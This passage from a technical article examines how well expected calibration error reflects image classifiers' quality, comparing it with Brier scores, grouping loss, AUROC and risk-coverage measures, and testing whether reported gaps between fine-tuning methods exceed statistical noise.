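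ECE relates only to the calibration part. The true calibration error is the average of $|C-\pi|$, and the calibration part is the average of $(C-\pi)^2$. If the true calibration error is $\tau$, the calibration part lies between $\tau^2$ and $\tau$, so one is zero exactly when the other is. Neither depends on the discrimination part.

Two hypothetical models each classify 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The first has a confidence of 0.8 on every image. The second has a confidence of 0.99 on 700 images and gets 665 of them right, an accuracy of 0.95. On the other 300, it has a confidence of 0.55 and gets 135 right, an accuracy of 0.45. The second model is therefore overconfident in both groups.

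| Model | ECE | Calibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Informative confidence | 0.0580 | 0.0041 | 0.0525 | 0.1600 | 0.1116 |

The second model has the worse ECE and the better Brier score. It is also more useful to someone who can check 300 of the images by hand. Checking its 300 least confident predictions leaves 35 errors among the other 700. The first model's confidence scores don't help in choosing which images to check, and checking 300 at random would leave about 140 errors.

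A model can have good discrimination without having learned what was intended. Suppose a model recognises only which of the four HAM10000 collections an image comes from, perhaps by the camera, and cannot distinguish between lesions within a collection. It always predicts "nevus", with confidence equal to that collection's share of nevi. Its ECE is zero, its accuracy is 67%, and its discrimination part is 0.057, about a quarter of the uncertainty part of 0.221.

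The Brier score for this event does not measure accuracy either. The untrained head on Pets scores about 0.026, better than both models in the table, because it gives its predictions a low chance of being right and they are nearly always wrong. The multi-class Brier score does reveal the problem. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets over all classes, where the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect model to 2 for the worst possible one, and the untrained head scores 0.973.

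In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used a class-wise version of this split to re-examine a recalibration experiment by Gupta and Ramdas, who had compared methods by a class-wise calibration error without reporting accuracy or a proper scoring rule. Their best method was histogram binning, which replaces each probability in a bin with the class's frequency in that bin. They applied it to each class separately and did not rescale the results to sum to one.

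Resin averaged the results of seven convolutional networks on each dataset. The Brier figures below are averages over classes, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.1% | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10, histogram binning | 89.0% | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 |
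| CIFAR-100, histogram binning | 48.3% | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 |

On CIFAR-100, histogram binning cut the calibration part by more than 90%, but the share of images misclassified rose from less than a quarter to more than half. The method erases differences between probabilities in the same bin, so the most probable class may no longer rank first. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one recovered some of the discrimination but none of the accuracy. A smoothed form of isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, also lowered the calibration part but kept accuracy at 95.0% and 77.3%. These results concern class-wise calibration, not top-label ECE, but choosing a method by the calibration part alone would likewise have favoured histogram binning.

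### A more accurate model or a better calibrated one

The choice is harder when one useful model is more accurate and another has a lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues compared such pairs by their cost in selective prediction, where the user can reject a prediction if the model's confidence is low, for example by referring a medical image to a doctor. Each rejection, or abstention, has a fixed cost, whether or not the model would have been right. An accepted prediction costs nothing if it is right and incurs a misclassification cost if it is wrong. With an abstention cost of 1, a misclassification cost of $\kappa$, an abstention rate of $r$ and an error rate of $e_r$ among the accepted images, the average cost per image is

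$$r + \kappa\,(1-r)\,e_r$$

In their main comparison, Minderer and colleagues used two BiT models on ImageNet, one with 936.5 million parameters and one with 25.5 million. The larger model's classification error was 0.08 lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. At abstention rates up to 70%, the larger model had a lower cost at every cost ratio they tested, with $\kappa$ from 1 to 100. They considered higher abstention rates mostly impractical because the model would then be of little use. For the model families and costs they studied, they advised always choosing the most accurate model.

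Other pairs gave similar results. Minderer and colleagues compared a small ViT (error 0.194, ECE 0.010) with a large one (error 0.118, ECE 0.017), and the large one incurred a lower penalty in every setting. In a more even comparison, a ViT-B/32 had an ECE 0.03 lower than that of a ResNeXt, a convolutional network, but an error 0.03 higher. The ResNeXt still incurred a lower penalty in most practical settings. The ViT did better only in a few cases, at very high abstention rates, where only the most confident predictions remain and accuracy on the other images no longer matters.

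However, this cost calculation is largely insensitive to miscalibration. At a given abstention rate, both models have the same abstention cost, and each rejects its least confident predictions. The cost then depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. Halving every confidence would greatly increase a typical model's ECE but leave its cost unchanged.

The values matter if the user sets a confidence threshold from the costs instead of fixing the abstention rate. If a prediction has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $\kappa(1-p)$ on average, so it is worth accepting when $p$ is above $1 - 1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 10$, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose two models produce these predictions on 1,000 images:

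| Model | Images | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.99 | 594 |
| A | 400 | 0.93 | 286 |
| B | 500 | 0.98 | 490 |
| B | 500 | 0.62 | 310 |

Model A has 88% accuracy and an ECE of 8.6%, while model B has 80% accuracy and an ECE of zero. Each error carries a penalty of 10 and each abstention a penalty of 1. A has the lower total penalty at any fixed abstention rate, but B has the lower total when the user applies a confidence threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the user accepts all 1,000 of A's predictions, including 120 errors, for a total penalty of 1,200. The user accepts only 500 of B's predictions, including 10 errors, and abstains on the other 500, for a total of 600.

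Recalibration would put A ahead again. If held-out images showed that predictions made with 0.93 confidence had an accuracy of only 0.715, the user would abstain on those 400 images and accept the other 600, with 6 errors, for a total penalty of 460. Poor discrimination is harder to repair. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about logistic recalibration, which is similar to Platt scaling and cannot improve discrimination because it leaves the cases in the same order. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes.

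There is thus a good case for choosing the more accurate model and recalibrating it, provided there are enough labelled images. If there are not, the better calibrated model may be the right choice, especially if the difference in accuracy is small and people will act on the confidence values. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives a two-class example in which one model ranks cases slightly less well than another but is much better calibrated and has a lower log loss. Bröcker notes that no general rule determines which of two miscalibrated forecasts will score better, even when one contains all the information in the other.

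The choice can also change if some mistakes are worse than others. Minderer and colleagues weighted all misclassifications equally, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole is usually worse than the reverse. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends assigning a penalty to each combination of true class and decision. With such penalties, a skin-lesion model that finds most melanomas could be better than one that always predicts "nevus", even if its accuracy were below 67%.

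### Reading ECE beside accuracy

Defenders of ECE can reply that it was never meant to measure accuracy, and that a reader who sees both numbers will not mistake an untrained head for a good classifier. Reporting accuracy would also reveal the failure on CIFAR-100 and the cases where ECE and accuracy both fall on corrupted images.

This is a fair defence of ECE as one measure among several, but readers still need the class frequencies to interpret the two numbers. An accuracy of 67% and an ECE near zero may look respectable to someone who does not know that 67% of HAM10000 images show nevi. In 2018, Tschandl and colleagues counted nevi in 11,861 of the 13,786 images in the larger ISIC archive of skin images, so always predicting nevus would have been 86% accurate there.

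Accuracy and ECE together can still fail to reveal that a model's confidence is useless for telling which predictions are correct. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) demonstrates this with mean replacement recalibration, which keeps a model's predicted classes but replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy on held-out images. This leaves accuracy unchanged and brings ECE close to zero.

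They tested it on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 10,000 validation images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. They computed ECE with 15 bins. For scores that need a probability for every class, they divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Multi-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
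| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement is the best of the three on accuracy and ECE, but it is worse than doing nothing on log loss and Brier score. Using equal-mass bins or smoothed ECE does not reveal the problem, since mean replacement scores 0.18% on both.

Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers reported only accuracy and measures similar to ECE. One was the 2019 paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues on how mixup, which trains networks on blended images, affects calibration. Chidambaram and Ge do not dispute these papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed. They worry that a less obvious method could combine some of the same trick with a real improvement, and that accuracy and ECE alone would not show how much of the gain was real.

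Ferrer would use calibration measures only for diagnosis. A large calibration error indicates that a recalibration step is worth adding, but Ferrer argues that a proper scoring rule should be used to choose between two systems. Chidambaram and Ge instead recommend reporting both a calibration measure and a proper scoring rule. They also note that a simpler check can detect mean replacement. The check computes the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is 0.5 when all predictions have the same confidence, regardless of accuracy.

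## Low ECE with overconfident mistakes

An accurate model can have a low ECE even if it assigns full confidence to every mistake. Suppose a model classifies 99% of its test images correctly and assigns a confidence of 1 to every prediction. All its predictions fall in one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01, so its ECE is 1%. Overconfidence can't raise the ECE any further at this accuracy, because every wrong answer already has the maximum confidence.

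### The cap set by the error rate

To see how this works for any model, split ECE into an overconfident part $O$, which sums the contributions of bins whose confidence is above their accuracy, and an underconfident part $U$, which sums the rest. *V-ECE* proves that the true calibration error of a two-class model splits in the same way. Let $e$ be the error rate over the whole test set. Then $O$ can never be larger than $e$:

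1. Confidence is at most 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most $1 - \text{acc}(B_m)$, which is the bin's error rate.
2. Multiplying by the bin's share of the images, $|B_m|/n$, shows that the bin contributes at most its number of errors divided by $n$.
3. Adding up the overconfident bins gives at most the total number of errors divided by $n$.

$$O = \sum_{m:\,\text{conf}>\text{acc}} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big) \;\le\; e$$

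The overconfident part of ECE equals the error rate only if all the errors fall in overconfident bins where every confidence is 1. Otherwise it is lower. The underconfident part can exceed the error rate. For example, a model with 99% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 on every image has an ECE of 39%. So if a model's ECE is higher than its error rate, at least one bin must be underconfident.

Dividing $O$ by the error rate $e$ shows how severe a model's overconfidence is relative to how often it is wrong. The ratio is 1 for the model that is certain of every mistake. In the earlier worked example, the ECE of 4.95% came entirely from overconfident bins and the error rate was 19.6%, so the ratio is 0.25. The model that is certain of every mistake has four times that ratio, even though its ECE is only about a fifth as large.

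The ratio has a simple meaning when every bin is overconfident. If $\bar c$ is the mean confidence and $a$ is the accuracy, then

$$\frac{O}{e} = \frac{\bar c - a}{1 - a} = 1 - \frac{1 - \bar c}{1 - a}$$

Here $1 - \bar c$ is the error rate that the confidences imply. In the worked example, this is about 147 errors in 1,000 images, but the model made 196, so about a quarter of its errors were in excess of the implied number.

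*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar measure for the most confident predictions. Its overconfidence error is the error rate of predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate they could have if their confidences were calibrated. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored 6.75, so about 2% of these predictions were wrong. For these predictions, the ratio of overconfidence to errors is at least $1 - 1/6.75$, or 0.85.

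Chance inflates the ratio on small test sets, just as it inflates ECE. With 15 equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated model with all its confidences near 0.99 would have an ECE of about 0.5% by chance on the 3,669 test images of Pets. Roughly half of this would come from bins that look overconfident. Dividing that half by the model's 1% error rate gives a ratio of about 0.25, the same as in the worked example, so this value would not be evidence that such a model is overconfident.

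Very confident mistakes show miscalibration only if there are more of them than the model's confidence implies. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes about 100 errors among 10,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.99.

### Groups that share a confidence

Finer bins can undo cancellation between confidence levels, but not between groups of images that share the same confidence, as the HAM10000 collections showed. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 500 scans from hospital A and 500 from hospital B. It classifies all the scans from A correctly but only 400 of those from B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE and true calibration error are both zero, whatever bins are used. But it is underconfident by 10 points at A and overconfident by 10 points at B, where it makes all 100 of its mistakes.

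The same thing happens if A and B are two predicted classes. For a two-class model, class-wise calibration would reveal it. This property requires the following for each class $k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of that class:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid p_k = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

When the model gives class A a probability of 0.9, A is the true class 100% of the time. When it predicts B with a confidence of 0.9, it gives A a probability of 0.1, but A is the true class 20% of the time. Both probabilities for A are off by 10 percentage points. But class-wise calibration may not show the difference between the hospitals, because each class can include scans from both.

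Subgroup calibration requires predictions with confidence $p$ to be right a fraction $p$ of the time within each group of images, such as those from one hospital or one type of camera. Someone has to choose the groups and record which group each image belongs to. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a stronger version, multicalibration, which covers every subgroup that an algorithm can efficiently identify.

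Checking many groups takes many images. On the 99 or so test images of one breed in Pets, a perfectly calibrated model with all its confidences near 0.95 would have an average ECE of nearly 7% with 15 bins. The signed gap is more practical because it needs no bins, and its standard deviation for one breed would be about 2.2 points. Even so, one or two of the 37 breeds would have gaps more than twice that large by chance.

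Medicine offers a strong reason to check reliability within groups despite the noise. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, compared eight techniques on pulse signals from optical sensors, for tasks such as detecting an irregular heartbeat. They measured reliability over the whole test set and within groups of similar examples, and the group measurements revealed practical information about the models that the global ones missed. They point out that a diagnosis often rests on one or a few measurements of a patient, so reliability averaged over a population may be a poor guide to reliability for that patient.

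### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure how much the chance of being right varies among images with the same confidence, without naming the groups in advance. The earlier split of the Brier score used the confidence $C$, the mark $A$ for a right or wrong prediction, and the chance $\pi$ of being right at that confidence. Adding $q$, the chance of being right on one particular image, gives a different split:

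$$\mathbb{E}[(C-A)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-\pi)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\pi-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The calibration part is the same as before, and the middle part is the grouping loss. If every scan at hospital A has $q = 1$ and every scan at B has $q = 0.8$, then $\pi$ is 0.9 for every scan. The calibration part is 0, the grouping loss is 0.01 and the irreducible part is 0.08.

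*Beyond calibration* gives a starker example, in which a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Half of them could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer and half to a subgroup in which only 20% do, since the average would still be 0.6.

Nobody can observe $q$ for a single image. If the image has one unambiguous label, the prediction is simply right or wrong, so $q$ is 1 or 0 and the irreducible part is zero. The grouping loss then includes every difference between images that the confidence fails to capture. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate only a lower bound on it, from differences that a simple algorithm can find in the network's own features. Their procedure for image models has five steps:

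1. Run the network on the test images and record each confidence, whether the prediction was right, and the features that enter the last layer.
2. Split the images into two halves with the same distribution of confidences. To test a recalibrated model, fit isotonic regression on the first half and apply it to both.
3. Sort the images into 15 equal-width confidence bins.
4. In each bin, use the first half to train a decision tree that divides the images into regions of differing accuracy, with at most one region for every 30 images.
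5. Measure each region's accuracy on the second half and compute how far the regions spread around the accuracy of the bin.

The estimate subtracts the spread expected from sampling noise alone and the spread caused by accuracy changing with confidence inside a bin. Wide bins understate calibration error, but without the second correction they would overstate the grouping loss.

They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on its validation images and on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and tattoos. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design.

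| Test set | Network | Accuracy | Calibration loss, original | Calibration loss, recalibrated | Grouping loss, recalibrated (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ViT-B/16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet-R | ViT-L/16 | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
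| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Recalibration removed the calibration loss on ImageNet-R but left the grouping loss about the same. The square root of the grouping loss gives a typical distance between a region's accuracy and that of its bin. This distance is about 20 percentage points for the recalibrated ConvNeXt and about 14 for the ViT-B. Before recalibration, ConvNeXt had the lower calibration loss, so comparing the two networks on calibration alone would have favoured the one with the larger grouping loss.

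Any recalibration that uses only confidence has this limitation, because it treats all images with the same confidence alike. On ImageNet-R, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic the pictures were and their type of rendition. For example, the networks did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery and tattoos.

The near-zero values on ordinary ImageNet are reassuring for a model whose test images resemble its training images. But they are lower bounds, and the tree may have missed some differences. These networks were also not fine-tuned for a new task, so the values may not hold for a ViT fine-tuned on a few thousand images.

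### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has zero ECE, as the mean-replacement experiment showed, but its confidence does not help find errors. Several measures directly test whether a model's confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct predictions.

The simple check that detects mean replacement, which compares the confidences of random right and wrong predictions, is called the AUROC for errors:

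$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

For error detection, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 1 if every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is uninformative. In medical papers, AUROC more often measures how well a model's score separates patients with a disease from those without it. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, found that recalibration cut ECE by 54 to 77% in six tests while AUROC, which there measured the ranking of classes rather than the detection of errors, rose by only about 0.001.

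A risk-coverage curve shows what happens in selective prediction as the confidence threshold $\tau$ rises. Coverage is the share of images that the model still answers, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau,\ c_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau\}}$$

If confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

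The third measure is the mean confidence on wrong answers, $W$. It is most useful beside $R$, the mean confidence on right answers, and the two are linked to the signed gap:

$$\bar c - a = e\,W - a\,(1 - R)$$

A signed gap of zero means only that the total confidence on wrong answers equals the total shortfall from 1 on right answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the equation gives a mean confidence on wrong answers of $W = a - \text{Var}(C)/e$. This is highest when confidence never varies, where it equals the accuracy. A calibrated model with 99% accuracy can therefore have a mean confidence of 0.99 on its mistakes.

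The two models from the Brier score example, both with 80% accuracy, show how these measures differ from ECE.

| Model | ECE | AUROC for errors | Risk at 70% coverage | AURC | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 0% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Informative confidence | 5.8% | 0.83 | 5% | 0.073 | 0.63 |

AUROC can also miss overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) illustrate this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* with a simulation of 10,000 predictions. One model is perfectly calibrated, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other makes the same predictions but replaces each confidence $p$ with $0.9 + 0.1p$. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82. Their mean confidence on wrong answers does differ, and in theory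 is 0.33 for the first model and 0.93 for the second.

Whether that difference matters depends on how people use the confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that ranking alone is enough if the user sets the threshold from validation images, for example to reject the least confident 20% or to keep errors below 5%. Calibration matters when the user reads the confidence value itself or, as in the earlier cost example, sets the threshold from costs.

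Jaeger and colleagues also disagree with Bernhardt and colleagues about which measure to prefer. Bernhardt and colleagues use AUROC because AURC mixes the quality of the confidence with the accuracy of the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues use AURC because it measures both. A training method can improve AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect, but AURC penalises those mistakes.

In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability of the true class, had an AUROC of 88.9%. Averaging 50 predictions with parts of the classifier randomly switched off gave a lower AUROC of 87.5%, but it also raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5% and had a lower AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073. AUROC is a more direct measure for comparing confidence scores on a fixed set of predictions, while AURC or the risk at the intended coverage is more relevant for choosing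 a model to use.

### Fine-tuned ViTs that are certain of their mistakes

Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on six datasets and used its ordinary softmax confidence to detect errors. These are their averages over five runs on test images similar to the training images:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 99.6% | 98.1% | 0.09 |
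| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 94.9% | 0.95 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) | 97.9% | 94.3% | 1.89 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.7% | 90.2% | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 90.3% | 14.2 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 72.8% | 86.5% | 86.1 |

The BREEDS and SVHN models have almost the same accuracy, so the overconfident part of ECE has a similar cap for both, 2.1% for BREEDS and 2.3% for SVHN. But the SVHN model's AURC is more than twice as high, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

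These results depend on the numerical precision of the stored confidences. With the usual 32-bit numbers, confidences extremely close to 1 round to exactly 1, so those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. For the CIFAR-10 model, Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered AUROC from 94.90% to 85.85%. With 16-bit numbers, it fell to 69.30%. The 32-bit rounding has practically no effect on ECE because it changes each confidence by less than one part in a million.

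The fall in AUROC also implies that at least 20 of the model's roughly 112 errors on 9,000 test images had confidences very close to 1. A tie between a right and a wrong prediction counts as half a correctly ranked pair, so each tie can lower the total by at most half a pair. For AUROC to fall 9 points, at least 18% of the wrong predictions must have become tied with right ones, which happens almost only at such confidences. All 112 errors together could add no more than 1.24 percentage points to the model's ECE. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

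### When ECE and AURC rank methods differently

Better calibration often does little to help detect errors. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. None consistently beat the softmax confidence at detecting errors, although several came from methods known for improving calibration. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) cites earlier work in which calibration had little effect on error detection among models of similar accuracy.

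Han and Hwang (2025), in *D-TPT*, provide a direct comparison for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The methods keep the ViT's weights fixed and tune the text prompt separately for each test image. TPT makes the predictions more confident. C-TPT, O-TPT and D-TPT each add a term that limits the resulting overconfidence. In one experiment, all of them started from a prompt that an earlier method had learned from labelled images. The results are averages over 11 datasets:

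| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning at test time | 63.11% | 5.20% | 189.92 |
| TPT | 63.96% | 18.58% | 190.82 |
| C-TPT | 64.04% | 9.95% | 188.13 |
| O-TPT | 63.60% | 7.80% | 187.97 |
| D-TPT | 63.20% | 6.96% | 195.41 |

D-TPT has the lowest ECE of the four tuning methods but the worst AURC. Its accuracy is 0.4 points below O-TPT's, which would explain roughly 4 points of the 7.4-point AURC gap between them. The rest of the gap suggests that D-TPT's confidences are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

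The result depends on the starting prompt. With "a photo of a" followed by the class name, D-TPT had the best ECE and AURC. TPT again had by far the highest ECE, at 11.42% against 4.97% for C-TPT, but its AURC was slightly better than C-TPT's, at 185.64 against 187.50. With this prompt, TPT's higher accuracy is enough to explain its AURC advantage, so it is not evidence that TPT's confidences rank errors better.

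To remove the effect of accuracy, one can compute the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value that a model with the same accuracy could reach. That minimum comes from a perfect ranking, which puts all right answers before all wrong ones and gives an area of $e + a\ln a$, or 0.021 at 80% accuracy. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) reports that a ViT's excess AURC on ImageNet was about half that of ConvNeXt and of two other transformers, Swin and CaiT.

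### The classes below the top one

AUROC for errors and risk-coverage curves, like top-label ECE, ignore every probability except the highest. A model could redistribute the remaining probability among the other classes without changing any of these measures, even though in medicine that redistribution can change the treatment.

Ferrer points out that the available decisions need not match the classes. A doctor looking at a brain scan may choose between surgery, sending the patient home and ordering more tests. If $c_{kd}$ is the cost of decision $d$ when the true class is $k$, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost:

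$$\min_d \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, c_{kd}$$

Every class probability enters this sum, including those of classes that the model ranks second or third.

Suppose two models classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Both predict "benign" with a confidence of 0.70 for the same 100 patients, of whom 70 have a benign lesion, 25 have cancer and 5 have neither.

| | Benign | Malignant | Normal |
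|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Actual share | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Both models have 70% accuracy and an ECE of zero on these patients. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 20 units of harm, an unnecessary biopsy as 1, and any other outcome as 0. A biopsy is then worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above 1/21, or about 0.048. Using model A's probabilities, doctors would biopsy all 100 patients, 75 of them unnecessarily, for a total harm of 75. Using model B's probabilities, they would biopsy no one and miss 25 cancers, for a total harm of 500.

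A reliability diagram of the predicted probability of cancer, binned over all the test images as in SCE, would reveal the problem. The bins around the biopsy threshold matter most, so a lowest bin from 0 to 0.1 would be too coarse for this decision.

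## Comparing fine-tuning methods by ECE

Papers on new fine-tuning methods often report ECE to a hundredth of a percentage point and rank the methods by it. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, fine-tuned a ViT-L/16, which has about 305 million parameters, in three ways:

- LoRA learned its low-rank correction $BA$ for two of the matrices (query and value) that each layer uses to mix the patch vectors.
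- DoRA splits a weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction. It applies a LoRA correction to the direction only.
- BaLoRA, the new method, adds random noise to the entries of $A$ during training, and a small extra network sets the noise level for each image. After training, the user can either drop the noise and merge the weights as in LoRA, or average several noisy predictions.

Coscia and colleagues used the official test sets and computed ECE with 15 bins and no temperature scaling. These are their results, in percent:

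| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy: LoRA / DoRA / BaLoRA | ECE: LoRA / DoRA / BaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 98.93 / 99.03 / 99.04 | 0.81 / 0.73 / 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 93.59 / 93.44 / 93.62 | 4.25 / 4.45 / 4.12 |
| Oxford Pets | 3,669 | 93.96 / 94.01 / 94.07 | 3.39 / 3.28 / 3.33 |
| Oxford Flowers | 6,149 | 99.44 / 99.48 / 99.61 | 0.62 / 0.70 / 0.63 |

BaLoRA has the highest accuracy on all four datasets. Its ECE is the lowest on the two CIFAR datasets and the second lowest on the other two. The results don't include ECE for full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether LoRA is better calibrated than full fine-tuning.

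### Setting the gaps against chance

The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ test images is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The table below compares this error with the largest gap between any two of the three methods. The last column gives the highest possible noise floor for 15 bins. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Standard error of accuracy | Largest accuracy gap | Largest ECE gap | Noise floor, at most |
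|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Most of the gaps are no larger than one standard error. On Pets, the most accurate model classifies only about four more photographs correctly than the least accurate. When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so its standard error is similar to that of accuracy. By that standard, only the ECE gap between DoRA and BaLoRA on CIFAR-100 stands out. Even that gap, 0.33 points, is slightly less than 0.35, the standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate sets of images.

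Every ECE in the comparison is more than twice the noise floor, so the models seem to be miscalibrated, but the results don't show which is best calibrated.

A paired test could detect smaller differences, because all three methods classify the same images. McNemar's test, a standard paired test for accuracy, uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, since an image that both get wrong favours neither. On CIFAR-10, LoRA made 107 mistakes and BaLoRA made 96. If they had 80 mistakes in common, LoRA alone would be wrong on 27 images and BaLoRA alone on 16, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. If LoRA's mistakes included all 96 of BaLoRA's, the split would be 11 to 0, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 1,000.

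Coscia and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the models share. With each model's confidence and correctness on every image, one could also do a paired comparison of ECE by repeatedly resampling the test images and computing both models' ECE on each resample.

Consistency across datasets is also evidence. If the three methods were equally good, BaLoRA would have the highest accuracy on all four datasets only one time in 81. Its ECE ranks, two first places and two second places, are weaker evidence because it would rank at least that well by chance about one time in five.

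Neither calculation accounts for the randomness of training. A second LoRA run with a different random seed would give a somewhat different accuracy and ECE. Coscia and colleagues show the spread over three seeds for a materials science task, but report no repeated runs or spread for the image results. However, none of the three Pets accuracies matches a whole number of correct answers out of 3,669, so the image figures could still be averages over runs or over batches.

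### Fewer mistakes or lower confidence

Coscia and colleagues suggest that BaLoRA's training noise and the penalty that controls it work by "discouraging overconfident predictions". But a model's ECE can also fall because the model makes fewer mistakes.

The paper doesn't give the direction of the calibration gaps, but if every bin is overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On CIFAR-10 that would be 99.74% for LoRA, 99.76% for DoRA and 99.75% for BaLoRA. BaLoRA would be about as confident as the other two, and its ECE would be lower than LoRA's only because it made 11 fewer mistakes. On Pets it would be the most confident of the three, at 97.40%. It would be the least confident only on CIFAR-100, at 97.74% against 97.84% for LoRA.

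On Flowers, that assumption cannot hold. The overconfident part of ECE is never larger than the error rate, and here all three models have an ECE above their error rate:

| Method | Error rate | ECE | Least possible underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.56% | 0.62% | 0.06 points |
| DoRA | 0.52% | 0.70% | 0.18 points |
| BaLoRA | 0.39% | 0.63% | 0.24 points |

Some of each model's ECE must therefore come from underconfident bins, provided that the accuracy and the ECE were computed from the same predictions. They might not have been for BaLoRA, which can run with or without noise. If its accuracy came from the merged weights and its ECE from averaged noisy predictions, the subtraction would be meaningless.

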